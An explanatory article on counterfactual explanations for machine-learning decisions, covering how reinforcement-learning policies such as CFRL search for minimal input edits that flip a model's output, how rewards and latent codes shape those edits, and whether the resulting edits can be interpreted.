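# Reinforcement-learning search for counterfactual explanations, and whether the learned edits can be interpreted

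## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what could be interpreted in it?

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's output by giving a changed version of the input for which the model produces a different, specified output. In the usual example, a bank uses a model to refuse a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and tells her that it would have offered the loan if she earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, as part of an argument about European data protection law. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they thought a bank could provide these without describing how its model works inside. Martens and Provost had earlier used a similar idea in document classification, removing words from web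 pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages "adult".

The *explained model* is the model that made the decision. An *edit* is the change to the input, here £15,000 more income. The *desired output* is the output the model should give for the edited input, here an accepted loan.

### The search as an optimisation

Many edits would flip the bank's decision, including a rise in income to £10 million. Wachter and colleagues asked for the smallest one. Write x for the original input, x′ for the edited input, f for the explained model, y′ for the desired output and d for some measure of distance between inputs. The edited input is then the solution of

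min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is zero when the edited input gets exactly the desired output, and grows as the output gets further from it. The second term grows as the edited input moves away from the original. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. Wachter and colleagues solved for x′, raised λ, and solved again until the output was close enough to the target. They started each run from different random values because the search can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Runs that end at different solutions give several explanations for the same decision.

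An optimiser that follows gradients needs a measure of how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each input. Ensembles of decision trees, which are among the best models for tabular data, have no usable gradients, and an outsider who can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs has no access to its gradients. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) states the problem without gradients, as finding the input closest to the original among all plausible inputs that get a different output. Reinforcement learning is one way to approach this problem using only the model's outputs.

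### What makes one edit better than another

Researchers score edits on several properties. *Validity* is the share of edited inputs that receive the desired output. *Proximity* is how far the edited input is from the original under the chosen distance measure. *Sparsity* is how many features, words or atoms the edit changes, depending on the kind of data. The closest edit is often, but not always, the one that makes the fewest changes.

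Take an invented lender that gives two points for each £1,000 of income and one point for each £1,000 of savings, and accepts anyone with 80 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000 has 70 points. Each of these edits brings her to exactly 80:

| Edit | Features changed | Sum of the changes (L1), in £1,000s | Straight-line distance (L2), in £1,000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up £4,000 and savings up £2,000 | 2 | 6 | 4.47 |
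| Income up £5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Savings up £10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Under straight-line distance, the closest edit changes both features. If distance is instead the sum of the changes, the closest edit is the plain raise, which is also as sparse as an edit can be. Sparsity alone doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, although one requires twice as much money as the other. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) makes the same criticism using salaries, noting that a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise count as equally sparse.

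Wachter and colleagues met this effect in a real dataset. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They then searched for edits that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. With a squared distance, scaled by each feature's standard deviation, the edits changed both the grade-point average and the LSAT score. They recommended a different distance:

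d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between people's values and the median. Dividing by it gives a change less weight if the feature varies widely across the data. The plain sum of absolute changes tends to produce sparse solutions, and the edits found with this sum did not change any grade-point averages.

The preference for sparse edits comes from psychology research suggesting that people can hold between five and nine pieces of information in mind at once. This is fairly weak support for a design rule. Brughmans and colleagues point out that researchers have run few user studies, and that in some of them people preferred the more complex explanation.

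*Plausibility* is how closely the edited input resembles real data. Brughmans and colleagues give the example of an edit that raises a loan applicant's age to 140. It changes only one feature and flips the output, but no such applicant exists. Nobody can measure plausibility directly, so researchers use stand-ins, such as the distance to the nearest real examples or the error that a network trained on real data makes when it compresses and rebuilds the edited input. Across 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible edits tended to be farther from the original input or to change more features. A credit example in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (2022) shows the same tradeoff. The closest edit under straight-line distance changed several features and included a negative credit amount. With a penalty on the number of changes and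 limits on which changes were allowed, one solution altered only the applicant's age, but the result still did not look like a real customer. Requiring the edited input to lie near the training data fixed that, but the edit then changed more features and moved farther from the original.

*Actionability* is whether the person could carry out the change. Karimi and colleagues distinguish it from plausibility with the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. A similar student born elsewhere is plausible and would probably get the visa, but the applicant cannot change her birthplace. Some features fall in between, such as a credit score, which people cannot set directly but can change by paying their debts regularly. Even when an edit changes only actionable features, the person may be unable to reach the exact input it describes. Verma, Dickerson and Hines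 (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, note that an applicant who earns a new degree also gets older while earning it. An edit that adds the degree but holds age fixed correctly describes how the model behaves, but the applicant cannot carry it out.

### Where reinforcement learning comes in

The optimisation above starts from scratch for each applicant. In *Efficient XAI Techniques*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) contrast it with methods that train one explainer in advance, sometimes with reinforcement learning, and reuse it for every new input. Reuse is much faster, but the explanations may be somewhat worse because the explainer learns what works in general instead of searching separately for each input.

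In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns a task by trial and error. It observes a *state*, takes an *action* that changes the state, and receives a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the function that maps each state to an action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the goal of training as a policy with a high *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a second function that estimates the return from a state or an action. These estimates help improve the policy during training and are usually not used afterwards.

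*Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026) applies this vocabulary to tabular data such as credit records. The state holds the applicant's current feature values and the class that the explained model currently predicts from them. An action moves one feature up or down by a fixed step. The episode ends when the predicted class flips or the steps run out, and the reward is higher when the class flips after few, small changes. Training produces an *edit policy*, a function that takes an input and returns an edit or the next step of one.

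A related literature uses the same terms, but there reinforcement learning trains the model being explained instead of searching for the explanation. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, trained an agent to move bicycles between five docking stations in a simulated city scheme, then asked why it chose a particular transfer. They explained the choice by finding a similar state in which the agent would have chosen a different transfer. They searched for such states with a generative network, a tree search and an evolutionary algorithm. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that changing only the current state may miss the cause of an agent's action. For example, an agent may turn right because it picked up a blue key some moves ago and is heading for the blue lock. A credit model has no such history, because it maps one application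 to one output. When an edit policy explains a credit model, only the search uses reinforcement learning.

### The edit, the policy and the explained model

Once a trained policy produces the edits, a person might try to interpret any of three things, and can easily switch from one to another without noticing.

The edit is the most tangible thing that could be interpreted. For example, "Raise income from £30,000 to £35,000" concerns one applicant and one decision. A reader needs to know what the features mean, but not how the search found the edit.

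A single edit policy covers all applicants. Interpreting it means describing which features it changes for which people, and in what order. These patterns come partly from the explained model and partly from the policy designers' choices. For instance, Saleem and colleagues give their policy no action for features that people cannot change, so such a policy will never edit an applicant's birthplace, however heavily the explained model depends on it. They also applied SHAP and LIME, two methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a model's output, to the policy itself. The current predicted class ranked among the three strongest influences on its choice of action. This finding applies only to the policy, because the predicted class is the explained model's output and not one of its inputs.

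The applicant presumably cares about the model being explained, but an edit reveals little about it. According to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts without describing the model's internal logic. Verma and colleagues add that it does not explicitly answer why the model decided as it did. It also shows only some of the dependencies. In the law school data, the edits for black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The edits for white students left race unchanged, but that is not evidence either way, since the search may have found a smaller change to another feature. An auditor who saw only the edits for white students could easily conclude that the network ignored race.

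### Verification by effect and semantic interpretation

*Verification by effect* means sending the edited input to the explained model and checking that the output changes. A program can do the whole check without explaining why the output changed. *Semantic interpretation* is a person's account, in concepts they already have, of what an edit changed and why that affects the model's output.

In the law school data, which code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, one black student had a grade-point average of 2.4, an LSAT score of 28.5 and a predicted grade well below average. Wachter and colleagues used a plain squared distance to search for a counterfactual with an average predicted grade. The search changed the grade-point average to 2.6, the LSAT score to 28.6 and race to −0.4. These edits achieve the target prediction, but they do not describe a possible student, because no race corresponds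 to −0.4. Wachter and colleagues themselves call such values meaningless. A reader can still learn that the network's prediction rises as the race number falls, but this describes a column of numbers, and the reader must first look up how the dataset codes race.

Wachter and colleagues then forced race to be 0 or 1, and the search made the student white and gave her a grade-point average of 4.8. The edit became readable when they switched to the distance weighted by median absolute deviation. If she were white and had an LSAT score of 35.8, her predicted grade would be average. The network had not changed. The edit was readable because of a constraint and a distance function, both chosen by people who knew what race and exam scores are. Those choices are fairly obvious for a table with three named columns but much less so for an image, where an edit can flip the output through pixel changes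 too faint for anyone to see. Researchers make adversarial examples this way.

A readable edit can fail the check by effect. "Earn £1,000 more" is clear, but it leaves the invented lender's applicant at 72 points. It is more troublesome when an edit flips the output and reads well but leaves its reader with a false belief about the model. Told that an income of £35,000 would have been enough, the applicant may reasonably conclude that this is the lender's minimum income. The edit fits that rule as well as it fits the points system, so sending it to the model again can't show which one the lender uses. Testing the same £35,000 income with £1,000 less in savings would show this, because a lender with a minimum income would still accept her, whereas the points system would give her 79 points and refuse her.

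## How does finding a minimal edit become a reinforcement-learning problem?

Gradient-based search works when the explained model's output varies smoothly. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so almost every small change has no effect and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. The same problem arises with a remote service that returns only "accept" or "refuse", whatever model it runs.

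A gradient can also easily lead to values that don't exist, such as an occupation halfway between clerk and technician. The effect of some changes depends on their order. Shavit and Moses (2019), in *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions*, give the example of studying for an exam, which may have a different effect before a full night's sleep than after one. The distance between two inputs doesn't measure whether any possible series of changes leads from one to the other.

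Random or evolutionary search can handle flat outputs and discrete features because it only tries edits and checks the results, but it has to start again for every applicant. Training one explainer for all applicants avoids this repetition, but as Chuang and colleagues point out, counterfactuals usually come without correct answers for a network to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't need correct answers because the agent learns by trying edits and observing the resulting outputs.

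Other methods also train a reusable explainer. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) trains one with gradients that pass through a probability model of the accepted class. *From Search To Sampling* (2025) uses the classifier to sort the training data into refused cases and confidently accepted ones, then trains a network to produce an accepted case when given a refused one. Both learn from real examples of accepted people, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent needs only inputs to practise on and a model to query.

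### The decision process

To use reinforcement learning, researchers write the search as a *Markov decision process*, a description of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the invented lender, the state must include the applicant's current income and savings and anything else that limits what can happen next, such as the number of moves left. Each action changes either income or savings, and a transition rule determines the next state. The episode ends when the lender accepts or the moves run out.

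The transition rule encodes most real-world constraints. Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, use it to prevent age and education from falling, so no policy can break that constraint. The rule can also be probabilistic; in one of their small examples, moving up an education level has a 50% probability of also moving the person up an age group. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) uses the same kind of process for people who carry out each step imprecisely. When outcomes are uncertain, the policy with the best average result may still leave some applicants on a very high-cost path. *SafeAR* (2023) criticises Verma and colleagues' method for this, because it minimises expected cost without measuring risk.

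### One step or many

A policy can also produce the whole edited input in a single action. The episode then lasts one step, and the problem becomes a *contextual bandit*, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup. The state is a compressed version of a time series together with its current and desired classes, and the action is a complete new compressed version. The reward is 1 if the explained model assigns the rebuilt series to the desired class, and 0 otherwise.

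One-step problems are easier to train on. When a reward arrives at the end of a long episode, the agent has to work out which earlier actions led to it. Critics usually handle this by *bootstrapping*, or training the estimate for one state partly on the critic's own estimate for the next, so errors can spread between states. A one-step critic only has to predict whether the edit will flip the output. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) give stability as an advantage of their one-step design.

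The multi-step version produces an ordered sequence of edits as well as the final edited input. An applicant who has to carry out the changes may need that order. It can mislead someone who wants to understand the lender's model, because the order is not part of the model's input. If the policy raises income first and savings second, that order comes from the transition rule, the reward or chance variation in training.

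### What the reward adds up to

The reward has to make the agent look for a small edit as well as a successful one. Let d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on be the distance from the original input after each step, so that d₀ = 0. In Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2021), in *Relax*, the reward at step t is

rₜ = (1 if the output has flipped, otherwise 0) − λ · (dₜ − dₜ₋₁)

The episode stops at the first flip, so the agent collects the 1 at most once. For an episode that flips the output at step T, the rewards add up to

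r₁ + … + r_T = 1 − λ · [(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_{T−1})] = 1 − λ · d_T

Each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final distance remains. An episode that never flips the output returns −λ · d_T. Whether or not the output flips, the return is 1 minus a loss, which adds 1 for failing to flip and λ for each unit of distance. The policy with the highest average return therefore has the lowest average loss, so the reinforcement-learning problem has the same solution as the optimisation problem. Wachter and colleagues multiply the error in the output by λ, whereas here λ multiplies the distance, so raising it favours smaller edits or none.

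Suppose a model computes the score 2a + b − 3, and its output flips when the score reaches 0. The original input, a = 0.5 and b = 1.0, has a score of −1. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in a and b, and λ is 0.1.

| Edit | Reward at each step | Final distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a by 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Raise a by 0.25, twice | −0.025, then 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
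| Raise b by 0.5, undo it, raise a by 0.5 | −0.05, then 0.05, then 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Raise b by 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best edit raises a, which has twice the effect of b per unit. The detour in the third row adds no net penalty, because undoing the change cancels the penalty for making it.

A flip is worth making only if 1 − λd is above zero, which means the distance d must be less than 1/λ. The nearest flip here is 0.5 away, so its reward is exactly 0 at λ = 2. Above that, the best policy changes nothing, even though the counterfactual still exists. Wachter and colleagues could adjust λ for each person until the output changed, but a trained policy normally applies one λ to everybody. A person whose nearest flip is farther than 1/λ therefore gets no valid edit, even from an optimal policy. When Chen and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10 on a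 sonar dataset, larger values gave sparser edits and lower validity. A policy's failure to flip someone's output is therefore weak evidence that the explained model's output is hard to change.

The cancellation also depends on every reward counting equally, however late it arrives. Chen and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting in their proof, but the algorithm they train with discounts later ones. This can change which edit earns the highest return. Suppose the agent can raise *a* by only 0.05 at a time but can raise *b* by 1.0 in one move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value Verma and colleagues use, raising *a* in ten moves returns about 0.87, while raising *b* in one move still returns 0.90. The policy should now choose the edit that is twice as far away. That may suit an applicant who wants a short plan, but it is no longer the minimal edit.

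### A budget in place of a distance

Shavit and Moses were among the first to describe this kind of search as a decision process, and believed they were the first to connect it with reinforcement learning. But researchers in text classification had already used reinforcement learning in 2016 to find words whose deletion changed a classifier's output. Shavit and Moses were interested in what a scoring system gives people an incentive to do. Their reward is the decision itself, such as a credit score, which the agent receives once, at the end of the episode, without discounting. The reward has no distance term. Instead, a budget of time, money or moves limits the edit, and the agent looks for the best result within it.

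The state has to include the remaining budget because the best next move can depend on it. Suppose a person's score has a low peak nearby on the left and a higher one farther away on the right, beyond a dip. With two moves left she should go left, but with three or more she should go right, even though her score will fall at first. A *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate result, never crosses the dip. Shavit and Moses prove that if a single policy is best for every budget, it must be the greedy one, because the greedy action is best with one move left and a policy that ignores the budget has to choose the same action however many moves are left. They also show that following the gradient is optimal for linear and logistic regression when people can change every feature freely and the budget limits straight-line distance. Planning ahead is useful for models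 with dips and bends, or for actions with delayed consequences.

Shavit and Moses queried an online score estimator published by the American credit-scoring company FICO, simulating an average household that suddenly owed $10,000. Under a greedy policy, the household skipped a payment because this hardly affected its score at first, but interest then forced it into bankruptcy in the second month. Under an exhaustive search over action sequences, given more than one month, the household declared bankruptcy immediately and started rebuilding its score sooner.

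They also kept the search fixed and changed the model. They used a dataset of American defendants to train two models to predict violent reoffending, one with access to race and gender and one without. On average, people could lower their risk scores further under the model without race and gender, and the gain was largest for black men. Because the search method and permitted actions were the same for both models, we can learn more about the models from this comparison than from a single edit.

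### Finding the first flip

Shavit and Moses used both the exhaustive search and the tree search, which start over for each person. They also trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action and can be used for everyone once trained, but it generally failed to match even the greedy policy. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that their reward arrived only at the end of an episode, which makes learning difficult.

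The small model above shows how difficult it is to find the first flip by chance. Suppose each action raises or lowers a or b by 0.1. The output can flip within five moves only if all five raise a, and an agent choosing at random among the four actions does this once in 1,024 attempts. With eight more features that don't affect the score, the odds fall to one in 3.2 million. Longer episodes improve the odds but use more queries. Until the first flip, the agent receives mostly distance penalties, which it can avoid most easily by leaving the input alone.

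One remedy is to reward partial progress. At every step before the flip, Verma and colleagues give the agent a reward equal to the model's probability for the desired class, if the model outputs probabilities. The reward for the flip, which they set at 100, has to be much larger, or the agent could collect more by staying just short of the boundary. Chen and colleagues instead add a curiosity bonus, which is higher for states the agent has rarely visited. Li and colleagues begin with random actions and later add noise to the policy's own choices. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a hybrid called FARE, in which a learned policy suggests actions and a tree search tries them out. Noise is added to the suggestions so that the search keeps considering alternatives.

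### What the queries pay for

Training sends many queries to the explained model before anyone asks for an explanation. Samoilescu and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 128 edited inputs at each, or 12.8 million queries. Li and colleagues' algorithm, as written, tests one edit at each of 50,000 steps. If a separate search took 1,000 queries per input, an illustrative figure, it would take 12,800 inputs for separate searches to use as many queries as the larger training run, and 50 inputs to match the smaller one. A bank explaining its own model pays only for computing time and may have millions of customers. An outside auditor with a limit on queries might never explain enough inputs to make up for the training, and may have to train again when the bank updates its model.

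Li and colleagues found the same pattern in running time. Methods that search separately for each input were fastest on small test sets, such as one with 28 series. On the largest sets, including one with 2,850 series, the trained policy took the least total time, even with training included. The separate-search methods use repeated gradient updates, so these results do not show how a policy would compare with a search that uses only the model's outputs.

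Training also doesn't guarantee more flips. Samoilescu and colleagues found that a random search for each input had higher validity than the main version of their policy on all five tabular datasets they tested, although it made larger changes to numerical features. Shavit and Moses instead sent about six million sets of answers to the FICO estimator and stored the scores. From then on, they used the score of the nearest stored set in place of the estimator, which gave them a rough copy of the model that they could search as often as they liked.

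### What the reward leaves out

A program can compute both parts of the reward, the flip and the distance, without information about what the features mean. Renaming a and b in the small model to "age" and "postcode" would change neither the rewards nor the best policy. The reward doesn't depend on whether an edit makes sense to a person. As in the law school search, any sense the edits make comes from choices people made beforehand, which now include the actions and the transition rule.

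Shavit and Moses showed how much the choice of actions matters by running the credit-score search with two sets of actions. In the simple set, each action raised or lowered the answer to one of the estimator's ten questions. The resulting advice was for the household in debt to have less credit-card debt, and for a household without debt to open more cards while keeping the date of its newest card unchanged. Both edits would raise the score, so they pass verification by effect. But nobody can carry out the second, and the first, which Shavit and Moses call "correct but useless", isn't an action.

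Shavit and Moses's realistic set contained eleven things a person could do in a month, such as opening a card and paying the minimum on the others. The reward was still the final credit score, but the search now produced plans that a household could follow, including the early bankruptcy. Because the search returned only a list of actions, Shavit and Moses had to work out for themselves that bankruptcy would have happened anyway and that declaring it early left more time to recover.

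## How does a policy write the whole edit in one pass?

CFRL (counterfactuals with reinforcement learning) is the one-step method that Samoilescu and colleagues designed mainly for tabular data. A single action has to produce a complete record, including every number and category. They train the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which outputs only continuous numbers, but categories such as occupation don't lie on a scale.

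They therefore first train an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, its *latent code*, and a decoder turns a code back into an input. The pair learns to reproduce real records as closely as possible, without using the explained model. Its weights then stay fixed, and the edit policy works only on codes. Adult, one of the test datasets, holds American census records with 4 numerical and 8 categorical features and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For this dataset, the code has 15 numbers, each between −1 and 1.

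### From a record to an edited record

One of their examples is a married man of 40 with a high-school education who works 60 hours a week in sales. The explained model puts his income at $50,000 or less, and the desired output is "more than $50,000". The method edits his record in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the record into a code.
2. The *actor*, DDPG's name for the policy network, receives this code, the current output, the desired output and a *conditioning vector* that lists the permitted changes. It returns a new code.
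3. The decoder turns the new code into a record.
4. Post-processing forces the record to respect the permitted changes.

The edited record gives him a master's degree and a white-collar job and leaves everything else alone, and the explained model's output flips.

For a numerical feature, the conditioning vector holds the largest permitted fall and rise, as fractions of the feature's range. If ages in the data run from 10 to 60, permission to add up to five years is stored as a fall of 0 and a rise of 0.1. For a categorical feature, the vector holds a 1 for each permitted value and a 0 for each forbidden one, so an immutable feature such as race has a 1 only for the person's current value. The limits are random during training, so one policy can serve users who set different limits. Drawing several sets of limits for the same person produces several different edits, but it lowered validity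 from 98.6% to 97.5% on Adult and from 86.8% to 76.6% on a dataset of forest types.

Post-processing clips each number to its permitted range and chooses only among permitted categories, so immutable features stay fixed whatever the actor does. It also repairs data types. Seldon's *CFRL* documentation gives the example of an age of 26 that the decoder outputs as 26.3. The edit isn't guaranteed to flip the explained model's prediction, because the method makes one attempt and doesn't search again if it fails. Seldon's software returns the model's output for each edited input, so users can see which edits failed.

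### Where the gradient comes from

The reward is 1 if the edited record gets the desired output and 0 otherwise. Like a decision tree's output, it is flat almost everywhere, so the actor has no gradient to follow.

The critic Q supplies one, because it is a neural network that takes the actor's inputs s and a proposed code z′ and predicts R, the reward for the explained model's output. Training reduces the squared error (Q(s, z′) − R)² over past attempts.

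Suppose the code were a single number a, and the explained model gave the desired output only when a was above 0.3. Attempts at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 would earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The reward is flat around each of these points, but the best-fitting straight line through all four is 3a − 0.4, so a linear critic would predict that raising a by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the reward. The slope comes from comparing attempts that flipped the output with attempts that didn't. A real critic can fit a curve, but it supplies a gradient in the same way.

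The actor's own training reduces

−Q(s, z′) + λₛ · (sparsity loss) + λ_c · (consistency loss)

The first term pushes the actor towards codes for which the critic predicts a flip. The sparsity loss adds up the changes to numerical features and the changes of category in the decoded record. Chen and colleagues put distance into the reward. Samoilescu and colleagues don't need to, because they can backpropagate the distance through their own decoder, which leaves only the flip to be learned by trial and error.

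The consistency loss encodes the edited record again and measures how far the result lies from z′. If the actor picks a code unlike any that real records produce, re-encoding the decoded record will often give a different code. Penalising this distance discourages such codes and helps keep the edited record realistic.

The actor follows the critic's estimate, which can be wrong. Training partly corrects the critic's errors, because a code that it overrates gets a reward of 0 when the explained model evaluates the decoded record, and the critic then trains on that result. Small random changes to the actor's codes provide new examples to train on, and a *replay buffer* stores up to 128,000 attempts for reuse.

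Working on codes probably also makes the first flip easier to find. In the small model of the previous section, an agent taking random small steps flipped the output once in 1,024 attempts. CFRL uses entirely random codes for its first 100 training steps, 128 at a time. Each code decodes to a whole new record, and with only two classes, some of these records should receive the desired output by chance.

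### Results on tables

Samoilescu and colleagues tested CFRL on five datasets and five types of classifier, including decision trees and random forests, with three random seeds. They edited up to 1,000 test inputs in each run and chose the desired outputs at random. The closest competitor was the random-search version of DiCE, which searches separately for each input and gradually increases the number of features it may change.

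| Dataset | Validity, CFRL | Validity, DiCE | Numerical distance, CFRL | Numerical distance, DiCE | Categorical distance, CFRL | Categorical distance, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 98.6% | 99.9% | 0.19 | 1.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Breast cancer | 99.2% | 100% | – | – | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Covertype (forests) | 86.8% | 92.7% | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Portuguese bank | 98.3% | 100% | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
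| Spambase (email) | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.17 | 0.28 | – | – |

CFRL flipped fewer outputs than random search and made smaller numerical changes, but it changed more categorical features on every dataset that had them. This is probably because random search can stop after altering one or two features but has no guidance about how far to move a number, whereas the actor has a gradient that shrinks numerical changes.

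The categorical distances appear to be shares of features. Every feature in the breast cancer data is categorical, so a valid edit must change at least one, and the average count couldn't be below 1. If so, CFRL changed about four of the nine features and DiCE changed between two and three. Keane and Smyth allow a sparse counterfactual at most two changes, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020).

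The Adult samples that Samoilescu and colleagues print are much easier to read. In 20 of them, the desired output is an income above $50,000. All 20 edits raise capital gain, and 18 change nothing else. The seven married people get a capital gain of between $5,744 and $6,383, and the 13 others get between $7,745 and $9,586. The policy is not allowed to edit marital status, but this difference suggests that the explained model's output depends on it. Alternatively, the policy might be writing larger gains than unmarried people need. Trying smaller gains on the same records would settle this.

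The 20 edits in the other direction are messier. Nine of them move the person to a blue-collar job and add a capital gain of $6 to $60. For example, a 44-year-old salesman becomes a blue-collar worker with a capital gain of $7. The $7 probably comes from the decoder, which doesn't reproduce zero exactly, but a reader would have to reset it to zero and query the model again to be sure. One of the other edits lowers education, occupation and capital gain together.

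### What the autoencoder costs on tables

Samoilescu and colleagues also trained a version that edits the features directly. With the same sparsity weight of 0.5, it flipped an average of 84.6% of outputs across all datasets and classifiers, compared with 96.4% for the version with the autoencoder. It also changed a smaller share of categories, 0.22 compared with 0.30, so latent editing might make edits less sparse.

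But direct editing was sparser partly because it failed more often. With a sparsity weight of 0.1, its validity rose to 96.0%, roughly equal to the autoencoder version's, and its edits were then larger. It changed 0.35 of categories, compared with 0.30 for the autoencoder version, and its numerical distance was 0.31, compared with 0.21. These figures are averages, and results varied a lot between datasets and classifiers.

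In an independent comparison, the number of features CFRL changed varied with the dataset. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, reimplemented CFRL and compared it with 26 other methods on up to 50 unfavourable decisions per dataset. Their version matched the original on validity and on leaving immutable features alone, but its sparsity and realism scores differed from the published ones. On COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants with seven features, three of them immutable, it changed one feature. On a credit dataset with 20 features, it changed more than nine on average.

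With a linear model on the credit data, four other methods that edit latent codes changed between 9 and 13 features, DiCE changed seven, and CoGS changed one. Several methods that follow gradients on the features themselves changed all 20. *TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) reports that two latent-space methods changed every numerical feature for nearly all inputs on financial and census data, but so did the direct optimisation that Wachter and colleagues introduced. Editing latent codes is therefore one of several causes of edits that change many features in tabular data.

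### Time series: realistic edits that touch everything

Neighbouring values in a time series depend on one another, so moving one point by itself leaves an unrealistic spike. A policy that changed points one at a time would also have an enormous number of possible actions. Li and colleagues therefore kept most of CFRL, including its autoencoder, critic and replay buffer. They dropped the conditioning vector and the consistency loss, and replaced the sparsity loss with a penalty on the absolute and squared changes to the series.

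They used 13 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification. The series have 24 to 2,709 points, and the training sets have 20 to 3,636 series. The comparison methods all search separately for each input. Three of them, Wachter and colleagues' optimisation, TimeX and Info-CELS, edit the series directly. Info-CELS learns which moments matter most and blends them with the nearest series from another class. A fourth method, Glacier, optimises a latent code.

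The policy flipped 95% of outputs on average, and between about 80% and 100% on individual datasets. TimeX and Info-CELS often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets, and Glacier fell to zero on some. For an auditor who can't test every method on every dataset, this consistency may matter more than a slightly higher best score. The trained policy takes only milliseconds per series.

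The policy's edits had larger total distances, both L1 and L2, than those of the three methods that edit the series directly. Its largest change at any single point was comparable to that of TimeX and Info-CELS. An invented series of 150 points shows how these results fit together:

| Edit | L1 | L2 | Largest change at one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 10 points by 1.0 each | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Move all 150 points by 0.3 each | 45 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

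The second edit has larger totals but no spike. Li and colleagues measured plausibility with three outlier detectors trained on the original data, where lower scores mean more typical series. On Isolation Forest, the policy's edits averaged about 0.15 and never exceeded 0.35, while the other methods' scores ranged from 0 to 1. On another detector, the policy's scores stayed below 0.1 on every dataset. A decoder trained on real series tends to produce typical ones, which helps explain these scores. That can't fully explain them, because Glacier also uses an autoencoder and scored as high as 1 on one of the detectors.

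The replay buffer seems to matter. Without it, validity on individual datasets ranged from 50% to 99% instead of 80% to 100%, although the median was slightly higher. Distances hardly changed. The edits that flipped the output became less plausible and more variable, so measuring only the flip rate would have missed most of the decline in quality.

### Why latent edits spread

An edit spreads more across a time series than across a table, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the decoder were linear, so that each point of the series was a weighted sum of the numbers in the code. Each point kept fixed would put one equation on the change to the code, and a nonzero change to k numbers can generally satisfy at most k − 1 such equations. Li and colleagues tried codes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers. On a series of 150 points, an edit could keep at most 63 points fixed with the longest code, so at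 least 87 would change. With the shortest code, at least 143 would change.

Real decoders aren't linear, so these counts are only a guide. They fit the Adult results, where the code has 15 numbers for 12 features, enough to change one feature while holding the rest fixed. Small shifts in the decoder's output also often disappear from the final edit, because the most probable category usually stays the same and post-processing drops the decimals of whole-number features. A heart trace has no categories, so small shifts remain in the edit.

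The spread can make an edit harder to interpret. Li and colleagues plotted the valid edits from each method on GunPoint, one of the 13 datasets, which tracks a person's hand as it draws a gun or points a finger. Most of the competing edits had abrupt distortions and unstable peaks. The policy's edits better preserved the smooth rise and fall of the hand, so they look more like movements somebody could make. But if an edit shifts the whole curve a little, a reader can't tell which moment in the movement decided the class. An edit confined to the last half-second would suggest that the class was decided there, even if its edges looked artificial.

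*M-CELS* (2024), which presents a method for making localised edits to multichannel series, claims that high sparsity keeps a counterfactual "meaningful and interpretable". It backs up the sparsity with measurements but assumes the link to interpretability. Li and colleagues point out that Info-CELS can produce an implausible result when it blends a series with a neighbour whose peaks come earlier or later, even though the output flips. A reader would then know exactly where the edit was, but the edit might not show a change that could happen in a real series.

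The code itself doesn't provide a simpler description either. The actor may have changed only a few of its numbers, but nobody has given those numbers a meaning. "The fifth number rose from −0.2 to 0.6" describes such an action exactly, but a reader learns nothing from it about hands or heartbeats.

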